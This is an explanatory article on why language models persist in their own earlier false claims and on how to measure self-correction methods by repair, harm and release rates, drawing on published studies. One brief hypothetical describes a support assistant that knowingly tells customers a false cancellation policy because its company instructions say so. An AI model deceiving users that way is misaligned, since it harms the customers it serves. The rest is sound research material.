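# Methods for getting a language model to abandon its own earlier false claims during a conversation

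## What it means for a model to be committed to an earlier false claim

A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives, which in a conversation includes its own earlier replies. Those replies sometimes contain fluent, confident falsehoods, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Commitment is the model's added tendency to repeat, defend or build on a false claim because the claim is already in that text. The model may do this even when it would reject the claim if someone asked about it separately.

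Users can counter a model's commitment to a false claim without retraining the model. They can ask it to check itself, insert a word that triggers a correction, have it verify each claim separately, delete part of the conversation, or have another model criticize the answer. A method may get the model to drop a false claim without leading it to the correct answer. The result depends largely on why the claim persisted.

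### How a model's own words become its input

A chat model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it reads its context, which is all the text it has at that moment: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and everything the model itself has written so far. From the context it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the context, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole answer to a given question is therefore a product:

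P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so a wrong token near the start of an answer is part of the input for every later prediction. When the user writes again, the software passes the model the conversation so far, which includes the model's first answer along with the user's question.

An instance is one run of a model with its own context. Two instances with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) can give opposite answers because their contexts differ. Most tests for commitment compare what a model writes in the earlier conversation with what it writes in a fresh context, which is a new call to the model without that conversation.

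Training does little to prepare a model for mistakes in its own output. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) describes exposure bias, the mismatch between training, where the model predicts the next token of reference text, and use, where it continues text it has generated itself, errors included. Pretraining minimises −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which rewards agreement with the training text and contains no term for truth.

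Sadi and colleagues also measured how far the context can override what a model has learned. They placed a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among unrelated true ones and then asked for the fact. Pythia-2.8B, a small model with the same attention mechanism as most deployed models, repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items, including most of those it answered correctly without context. However, the prompts contained worked examples that asked for answers from the text only, and the experimenters wrote the false statements. The result therefore shows how strongly context in general can influence a model's answers, but a test of commitment has to start from the model's own claims.

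### The snowballing experiment

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, ran such a test on ChatGPT (the model gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The right answer was always no.
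- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? Again the right answer was always no.

Because the right answer was fixed in this way, a model could support a wrong answer only with a specific false claim, such as an incorrect factorisation, the wrong senator's name, or a flight that is not on the list.

Zhang and colleagues also expected the questions to cause trouble for two reasons. First, people tend to say yes or no before they explain, and the models did the same. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Second, a model of this type can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. Earlier theoretical work had shown that it cannot solve large enough problems like the flight question in a single step, unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false. The first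 word was therefore close to a guess, and the explanation had to fit it.

ChatGPT answered 60.13% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 83.40%, and both models justified every wrong answer. In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues extracted the false supporting claim and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 had answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685), but when asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it answered no. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false supporting claims as false and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues count only these claims as snowballed hallucinations, and exclude those the model endorsed again in the new session.

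Results varied widely around these averages. On the prime numbers, GPT-4 rejected 346 of its 374 false factorisations, but ChatGPT rejected only 125 of its 339, so most of ChatGPT's errors there were not snowballing by this definition. The check is also a little lenient. Every number in the set was prime, so "no" was the right answer to every question about a factor, and a model that simply tended to answer "no" would have scored well.

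The models recognised that the supporting claim, that 13 was a factor, was false, but nobody showed that they would have answered the original question correctly in a new session. There is good reason to think they would not, since they would probably have answered too early again. The experiment thus contains two errors with different causes. The models gave a wrong answer because they answered before doing the work, and they then invented a factorisation because they had already given that answer.

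Zhang and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question makes the model reason before it answers, and it cut the average error rate to 9.40% for ChatGPT and 3.87% for GPT-4. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors were snowballed, but there were only 55 such cases, compared with 1,086 with the plain question. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, had almost no effect. At temperature 0.9, GPT-4's error rate was 81.67%, and it still recognised about 85% of its false claims as false when asked about them separately.

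The step-by-step result looks less general in the later conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024). The prompt did not help a third model, LLaMA-2-70B-chat, whose error rate stayed near 67%. It also worked poorly on questions that combined three of the original problems ("Are any of the following numbers not prime?"). GPT-3.5 got 60.20% of these wrong and GPT-4 got 56.87% wrong, and most of the wrong answers snowballed. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations instead of one, lowered LLaMA's errors on prime numbers but raised them on senators, with no change overall.

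Newer models have long since replaced all of these. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which was the change that helped most in 2023, so the 67% and 87% figures don't estimate how newer models behave.

### Newer evidence, and the role of model size

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a preprint from July 2026, Chakrabarti claims that the problem grows with model size. In the main test, Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote freely about several hundred topics. A Claude model with web search split each response into individual claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared how often a claim was unsupported after a supported claim and after an unsupported one. The comparison used only responses that contained both kinds, so that wholly unfamiliar topics would not drive the result.

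| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

Both error rates fall as the models grow, and from 1.7 billion parameters upwards the gap between them hardly changes. The ratio, which Chakrabarti stresses, rises at every step because the lower rate shrinks faster. Something similar applies to the preprint's opening claim that bigger models are "less reliable". On the same set of topics, the fitted rate of unsupported claims rises from 63% at the start of a response to about 72% at the end for Qwen3-0.6B, and from 11% to about 28% for Qwen3-32B. The larger model's relative rise is much steeper, but it is still far more accurate at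 both the start and the end.

Chakrabarti also tested an intervention in which a larger model of the same family scored the possible next tokens. Where the two models diverged sharply, Chakrabarti narrowed the spread of their disagreement while keeping its average fixed. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% in six models, which is evidence that such claims depend on what happens during generation as well as on what the model has learned. But the method requires running a stronger model alongside, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results and calls the outcome a ceiling. A further test applied the same correction only between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. That figure is hard to interpret because the test used only pairs whose second claim was already known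 to be unsupported, so almost any disturbance would have made some of those second claims correct.

The most important limit for the question of commitment is that Chakrabarti did not report asking the models about their false claims separately, so the table shows that errors cluster but not whether the models had the knowledge to avoid them. All the models also ran with their thinking mode off.

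Errors can cluster without causing each other, for instance when a response reaches a part of the topic the model has learned badly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether one error causes later ones. They had GPT-4o write short biographies, falsified the first sentence (by changing a birth date, say) and let the model continue. The share of supported facts in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over all the later sentences it was slightly higher than without the planted error. They concluded that long answers become less accurate mainly because the model runs out of facts it has learned reliably.

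This is compatible with the snowballing experiment because the two tasks differ in how much the later text depends on the first error. A model that gets a person's birth date wrong can still describe their films correctly, but a model that wrongly says a prime number is not prime can only support that claim with false factors. Commitment is probably strongest where later text has to justify earlier text, and weak where a response lists separate facts.

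### Four reasons why a false claim persists

A model may stick to a false claim whether or not it knows the truth, and the transcript can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, it helps to define knowing a fact as answering correctly in a fresh context that contains no earlier claim about it.

Sometimes the model never knew the truth. A user asks when a minor provincial official took office, and the model gives a wrong year, then describes a career that fits it. Asked again in a new conversation, it gives the same wrong year or a different one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead to some errors even if the training data contained none. Reconsidering the answer can't supply the missing fact, so the model needs outside information, such as a retrieved document, or has to admit that it doesn't know.

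Sadi and colleagues show how easily a model that doesn't know a fact can seem committed to a false claim about it. They collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which one of three newer models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with later errors dropped from 92.5% to 48.1%. This is little evidence that the models had known the right facts, because substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, and the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked them on their own. Most of the answers came from one small model, and obscure questions are the least likely to reveal suppressed knowledge. Even so, the experiment is a warning for every method that works by altering the earlier text, because later errors can fall by nearly half without the model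 knowing any more than before.

In other cases the model can produce the correct answer but repeats the false claim because of what it has already written. GPT-4's factorisation of 9677 is the standard example. Correcting this kind of error requires no new information. It may be enough to ask about the claim in a separate question, so that the model can evaluate it without having to justify its earlier output.

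A model can also make a false claim because it misreads the user. Suppose someone planning a trip through the American South asks for the capital of Georgia, and the model answers Tbilisi. The answer is false for this user, but a fact-checker who couldn't see the conversation would approve the sentence "The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi". Repeating the same question in a fresh context can easily lead to the same misreading. It helps if the user says which Georgia they mean, or if the model asks.

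Finally, a model may knowingly state a falsehood. For example, a company's instructions might tell a support assistant to say that customers can cancel only by telephone, while a policy document in the same context allows cancellation online. The assistant gives the false answer and repeats it when the customer objects. Checking the answer against the document would show that it is false, but the instruction would still produce it in every new conversation. Preventing this requires changing the instruction or whatever else rewards the false statement.

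In the strict sense, a model is committed to a false claim when it keeps making the claim because the claim is already in its context. Only the case of GPT-4's factorisation fits this definition. The relevant comparison is with the clean baseline, which is the same model's answer to the same question when the false claim was never in its context. With the obscure official, the baseline is wrong as well. With Georgia and the support assistant, the ambiguous question or the instruction stays in place and brings the error back. In practice, the cases can overlap. A model may invent the official's year because it doesn't know the real one, then invent a career to fit that year. Removing the first claim's influence would then help with the second, but it wouldn't make either claim true.

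### Keeping the claim in view, or changing what the model sees

Someone who suspects that a model is committed to a false claim can leave the claim in the conversation and ask for a correction, or change the model's context by asking a fresh instance or by deleting or rewriting earlier messages. Asking for a correction keeps the conversation whole, so the model can explain what was wrong and revise whatever depended on it. But the context still contains the false claim and every argument for it, and models tend to correct an error less readily in their own earlier words than in a user's message. Changing the context removes the claim's influence, along with the errors that old messages can carry into a long conversation (context pollution), but it may also remove sound work that the next answer needs. And if the first error came from the question itself, as with the hasty "No" about 9677,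 a new instance given the same question in the same form may well make the same mistake.

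## How to judge whether a method has worked

A method that makes a model drop a false claim may also lead it to substitute another false claim or change answers that were right. To measure how often each happens, a tester needs to ask the model the same questions, all with known answers, before and after applying the method, and score both sets of answers by the same rule.

### Five outcomes and three rates

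Each question then has one of five outcomes. The letters stand for the number of questions with each.

| Before | After | Outcome | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Kept | K |
| Right | Wrong | Spoiled | S |
| Wrong | Right | Repaired | R |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Exchanged | D |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Persisting | P |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- Release rate = (R + D) / (R + D + P), the share of wrong answers that the model gives up, whatever replaces them.
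- Repair rate, r = R / (R + D + P), the share of wrong answers that become right.
- Harm rate, h = S / (K + S), the share of right answers that become wrong.

The release and repair rates have the same denominator, so the difference between them is the share of errors that the model replaced with something other than the right answer, either a new error or a reply such as "I don't know". A reply of "I don't know" counts as released but not repaired if it replaces a wrong answer, and as spoiled if it replaces a right one. These replies are worth counting separately because users may well prefer an admission of ignorance to a new falsehood.

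Test sets made up of yes/no questions can't separate release from repair. A model that switches from a wrong answer can only switch to the right one, so D is zero. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models each question a second time. GPT-3.5 Turbo repaired 58.8% of its wrong answers on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but only 20.5% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The difference in the number of options may explain part of this gap.

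Many studies score answers only as right or wrong. This merges the last two rows of the table, so these studies can report repair and harm but not release. Tao, Friedland and colleagues also counted how often models changed their answers in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026). On a four-option test of mathematical reasoning, five models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, but accuracy hardly changed. Either the models replaced many wrong answers with other wrong answers, or they spoiled enough right answers to offset the repairs.

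Total scores from before and after the model reviews its answers are even less informative. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, reanalysed results that Huang and colleagues had published for GPT-4. Its score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. Nine answers were wrong at the start. GPT-4 may have corrected none of them and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made seventeen right answers wrong, so the share of errors it corrected could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

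A large gain can also conceal harm. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a second pass raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 25.5 percentage points. The model corrected 381 answers but made 44 of the 230 right answers wrong, a harm rate of 19.1%. An unchanged total may mean that the second pass had no effect. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 432 cases the software had kept the old answer by default.

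### When a method raises accuracy

Let a be the old accuracy, the share of answers that were right before the method. Afterwards the right answers are those that survived plus those that the method repaired:

new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

The release rate doesn't appear in this formula, because exchanging one error for another leaves accuracy where it was. The method helps only if the new accuracy is higher than a, which gives the break-even condition:

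a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r > a

(1 − a)r > ah

r/h > a/(1 − a)

A method raises accuracy only if its repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) divided by its harm rate (the share of right answers it spoils) is greater than the ratio of right to wrong answers at the start. That ratio is 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, because a better model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. Reitich points out that at 95% accuracy, a method with a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer.

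Yang and colleagues use the same formula with different names. Their Confidence Level is the share of right answers that the model keeps (1 − h), and their Critique Score is the repair rate. Two of the eleven models they tested show how much the starting point matters:

| GSM8K | Llama3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| Repair rate | 44.9% | 23.9% |
| Harm rate | 8.3% | 3.2% |
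| Repair rate divided by harm rate | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Ratio needed to break even | 2.4 | 14.6 |
| Accuracy after | 78.1% | 92.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed fewer of its right answers to wrong ones, and its rate of correcting wrong answers was higher relative to its rate of spoiling right ones. It still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

Newer models often fail the same test. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng independently derived the same condition and tried repeated self-correction on seven models. Only o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 did not lose accuracy, and GPT-5 was among the four that did. A harm rate of about 0.5% separated the two groups. Zhang tested 82 combinations of open-weight model and task, and a second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of them.

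A method can also easily achieve a high repair rate by making a model more likely to change its answers. When Yang and colleagues replaced their neutral request to Llama3-8B with a critical one, the average repair rate over three test sets rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the harm rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. A repair rate is therefore hard to interpret without a harm rate.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester applies two methods to the same answers.

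| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that become right | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong answers that become other errors | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that stay the same | 150 | 150 |
| Right answers that become wrong | 63 | 35 |
| Release rate | 50% | 50% |
| Repair rate | 20% | 30% |
| Harm rate | 9% | 5% |
| Repair rate divided by harm rate (2.33 needed) | 2.22 | 6 |
| Right answers afterwards | 697 | 755 |

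Both methods get the model to abandon half of its false claims, so a tester who counted only abandoned errors would rate them equally. But Method A leaves the model with three fewer right answers than before, while Method B leaves it with 55 more.

Method B wouldn't help every model. If another model started with 900 right answers and the two rates stayed the same, Method B would repair 30 wrong answers and spoil 45 right ones, leaving 885 right.

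Repair and harm rates may also change in practice, because they depend on the questions and on the kind of error. Reitich estimated both rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. The average prediction was off by less than one percentage point when the new problems had the same mix of levels, but by about seven when they all came from a single level. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that repair rates may differ between models because the models make different kinds of error. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's. A second look can catch such slips fairly easily, but it rarely helps a model that has set up the whole problem wrongly.

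### Repeating a method

If a method helps once, it is natural to apply it again. Provided that r and h stay constant, each round gives

next accuracy = r + (1 − r − h) × current accuracy

Accuracy stops changing when the repairs in a round equal the losses, which happens when accuracy reaches r/(r + h). In the invented example, Method A would settle at 69.0% and Method B at 85.7%. The starting accuracy affects only how long this takes, since each round multiplies the gap between current and final accuracy by 1 − r − h.

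Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, and their predicted curves closely matched the results of five rounds of self-correction on eight models. Llama3-8B also converged to the same accuracy whether they set its initial accuracy at 0%, 100% or in between. However, they showed the model only its latest answer in each round. In an ordinary conversation, all the earlier answers stay in the context, so the rates may shift as answers accumulate.

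The repair rate can also fall because the easy errors are corrected first. Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 40% chance of repair in every round and the other half have none. Ignoring spoiled answers, the repair rate is 20% in the first round, 15% in the second and about 11% in the third, although the method hasn't changed. Program repair shows a similar pattern. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised faulty programs in response to feedback for up to ten attempts, and 53% of the total improvement came at the first attempt. A limit calculated from one round is best treated as a guess until someone has run the later rounds.

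### Separating commitment from ignorance

A repair rate may be low because the earlier false claim still influences the model's answers or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. To tell which, the tester establishes a clean baseline by asking the same model the same question in several fresh contexts. If the model usually answers correctly there but repeats the false claim in the conversation, something in the conversation is causing the error, most likely the claim itself. One fresh answer isn't enough, because both it and the original error could be due to chance.

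Suppose the model in the invented example answers 120 of the 300 missed questions correctly in fresh contexts. A method that only removed the influence of the false claims should then repair about 120 answers, a repair rate of 40%. Method B's 90 repairs would be three quarters of that number. If the model answered only 30 of the questions correctly in fresh contexts, 90 repairs would mean that Method B had added something, such as more reasoning or outside information.

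The difference between these groups was large in the program-repair experiments, where the model made several first attempts at each task. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports that a failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one other first attempt at the same task had passed. In about 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program ten times. Where every first attempt had failed, the model may have repeated itself because it could not write a better program, rather than because it was committed to the first one.

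### Comparing methods at equal cost

Checking and revising an answer takes extra computation, which often helps by itself. Evaluators should therefore compare a method that uses three model calls with other ways of using three calls.

The simplest baseline is resampling, which means asking the question again in a fresh context and taking the new answer. Resampling also has a repair rate, the share of wrong answers that become right. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, on average 70% of its wrong answers will become right on the next try and 30% of its right ones will become wrong, so accuracy stays at 70%. Because resampling can repair many answers without improving average accuracy, even a high repair rate may be due to chance alone.

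Majority voting makes better use of the extra samples by taking the most common of several independent answers. If the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, at least two of three answers will be right 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for Method B. But if the model reliably gets the same 300 questions wrong, voting leaves accuracy at 70% and Method B is better. Finding out which case applies requires running the comparison.

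Tao and colleagues compared revising an answer with generating a new one. They repeated their four-option test ten times and found no significant difference for four of the five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it revised. The researchers recommend spending computation on independent samples or outside checks instead of repeated revision.

A model's repair rate can be compared with the rate expected from guessing. On a four-option question, a model that rules out its wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. When told which of their answers were wrong, DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3%, GPT-4o 33.4%, and Llama-3.1-405B 16.8%. Llama did worse than random guessing, presumably because it returned to its old answer or favored a particular other wrong answer.

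The comparison is also unfair if the model had too little computation for its first answer. Zhang measured an initial accuracy of only 17.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the older Llama3-8B. The models and prompts differ, but the low figure probably reflects how the test obtained the first answers, and a better first prompt would probably have produced much of the 25.5-point gain. In another of Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning on 650 of 1,319 first attempts. A second pass partly gives the model a chance to finish such an answer. For this reason, the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) examines whether self-correction improves the best possible initial response, which is a harder test than improving a weak one.

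The procedure also must not use the correct answer to decide which answers to revise or when to stop. If it does, no right answer is ever changed to a wrong one, so the harm rate is zero and accuracy after t rounds becomes 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ(1 − a), which approaches 100% for any repair rate r above zero. Method A would then appear to raise accuracy from 70% to 90% in five rounds, although accuracy would fall to about 69% if the procedure did not use the correct answer.

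### Planted errors and natural errors

Experimenters often plant errors by writing a false statement into the model's earlier text. They then know exactly where the error is and can give every model the same one. But a model may treat a planted error differently from one it makes itself.

Tests that plant errors in a model's earlier turns tend to overstate how well a method corrects the model's own errors. A planted error usually replaces a fact the model can state correctly, and it may be a statement the model would rarely generate. The model's own errors are harder for it to detect and replace, because they are statements it was likely enough to generate, often on subjects where it is unreliable.

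*Reviser* (2026) describes small models that can delete text as they write. When the experimenters inserted a repeated token, as if the model had just typed it, the main models had about an 85% probability of deleting it. They also used the delete action in at least 93% of their own texts. Yet their finished texts were no less repetitive than those of a comparable model without this training, and the share of repeated four-token sequences was 0.6 percentage points higher.

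Tao and colleagues found that models revised other annotators' answers more often than their own. Their published prompts label every earlier answer as another annotator's, even when the model wrote it, so the models were probably reacting to the content of the answers and not to the label. If so, telling a model that it wrote a planted error won't make it treat the error as it would treat one of its own.

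The prompt around a planted error can also encourage the model to repeat it, as in Sadi and colleagues' test with false capitals. A model often supports its own errors with an argument, as GPT-4 did with its false factorisations, while a planted error may stand alone or contradict the text that follows.

A test made up only of errors also can't measure how often a method makes correct answers wrong. Reitich tested for this by asking Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already worked. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included material from another model. To measure all three rates, a tester can have the model answer many questions, keep its right and wrong answers in their original contexts, and apply the method to both.

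## Asking the model to check its answer in the same conversation

The easiest way to question an answer is to ask the model, in the same conversation, to look at it again. The model's input then includes the original question and its first answer. When the request contains no information about whether the answer is right, researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, because any improvement has to come from the model's own abilities. The method needs no tools and takes two extra calls to the model.

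### The procedure

Most experiments follow the same three steps:

1. The user asks the question, usually with an instruction to explain the reasoning.
2. The user asks for a review. A common wording is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."
3. The user asks for a new answer: "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer."

A second round repeats the last two steps, so one round takes three calls in total and two rounds take five.

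*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which this method works. Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent friends and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, so it allowed for the absences twice and got $18. When asked to check its answer, it recalculated the number of bags as 12 and gave the correct total, $24.

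The same request can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. Asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" from five options. When asked to find problems with this answer, it replied that snakes also live in forests and near water. When asked to use those problems to improve its answer, it switched to "tropical forest".

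### The 2023 test by Huang and colleagues

Earlier papers had reported that self-correction raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and by about 15 on CommonSenseQA, which contains five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues repeated these tests and added HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, which the models had to recall from memory. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. To save money, they tested the other models on a random 200 from each. For HotpotQA, they used a set of 100 questions.

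The table gives the percentage of right answers. For the last column, the experimenters compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as one was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
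| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Every model lost accuracy on every test after two rounds of checking its answers, unless the answer key was used to decide when to stop. The earlier successes on these tests had relied on such a key. With a key, even random guessing can look like self-correction. On five-option questions, a program that picked a new option at random whenever the last one was wrong according to the key would fix half of the errors in two further attempts (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5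 reached when it revised its own answers with the key.

After two rounds of checking its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 gave its original answer 74.7% of the time. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. It changed its answers much more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there are plausible enough for a model to switch to one when asked to check its answer. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo kept more of their original answers than GPT-3.5 did.

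Their explanation for the losses is that a review request only adds more text to the context. The model bases its first answer on the question alone and its second on the question plus a hint that something is wrong, which contains nothing that helps solve the problem.

Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one test of a method called Self-Refine, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-correction had raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. But the requirement to use every concept was clear only in the feedback, not in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues stated it clearly in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

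Finally, they compared debate, in which several instances read and criticise one another's answers, with a majority vote among independent answers. A single GPT-3.5 answer was right on 76.7% of GSM8K. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, they reached 83.0% and 88.2%. Debate apparently helped because it drew on several answers, since voting among the same number of independent answers helped more.

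On GSM8K, generating three independent answers and taking a vote raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Generating an answer, reviewing it and revising it also takes three calls, but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Although the two tests used slightly different versions of GPT-3.5, the gap suggests that the model could solve many of the problems it had missed, and that reviewing its mistaken solution seldom led it to the right one.

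### Finding a mistake and fixing it

To correct its answer, a model must find the mistake and then replace it with something better. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, with almost perfect agreement. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

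Five models then had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but it was right only 52.87% of the time, even when it judged each step separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached 15% overall. Models also reported mistakes in solutions that had none more often when they made more separate judgements about each solution.

GPT-4 had not written the solutions, so commitment to its own answers can't explain its failures here. A model that overlooks a mistake in its own answer may be bad at spotting that kind of mistake in anyone's work.

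To test the second ability, Tyen and colleagues used the annotators' marks to find the first wrong step in PaLM 2's solution. They cut the solution off just before that step and had the model rewrite the step eight times, with some randomness. They used a version that differed from the original if there was one, and the model then completed the solution. As a comparison, they repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen step in place of the wrong one.

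| Task | Repair rate, true location | Harm rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Harm rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

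The experiment deleted PaLM 2's wrong step and everything after it from the context, and the model then wrote a different step. Nobody told the model that it had made a mistake, so the experiment is better evidence for deleting a false claim than for discussing it.

The harm rates also make the method look safer than it is, because the software left a solution alone if the annotators had found no mistake in it, so most right answers were never at risk. For most tasks, the rates are based on only about 45 right answers. Even with these rates, Tyen and colleagues calculate that accuracy on the swapped-objects task would rise to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but fall to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

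Without annotators, something else has to locate the mistake. In simulations, the gains from correction outweighed the losses on most tasks once the locator was right about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate than that. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes, and it beat ordinary prompting of PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but it was also not accurate enough.

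### Neutral wording and the case for intrinsic ability

Liu and colleagues argue that the fault Huang and colleagues found was in their prompts, not in the models. A request to "find problems" implies that there are some. Liu and colleagues wrote a neutral request instead: "Please verify whether the response above provides the most appropriate answer to the question." A final prompt then asked the model to answer the original question based on the responses so far. They avoided the words "correct" and "incorrect" because these led to more changed answers in their tests. They also set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most probable token.

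With both changes, all four tested models gained accuracy, by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points averaged over six tests. Under the "find problems" wording, three of the four lost 6 to 12 points.

Liu and colleagues also published counts of the changed and unchanged answers for some of the models, from which one can calculate all three rates:

| Model and test | Wording | Release rate | Repair rate | Harm rate | Right answers, before and after |
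|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | Find problems | 25.5% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 927 → 810 |
| | Neutral | 9.9% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 927 → 928 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | Find problems | 14.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% | 1,024 → 1,032 |
| | Neutral | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0% | 1,024 → 1,028 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Find problems | 72.7% | 36.4% | 7.4% | 189 → 179 |
| | Neutral | 45.5% | 27.3% | 1.1% | 189 → 190 |
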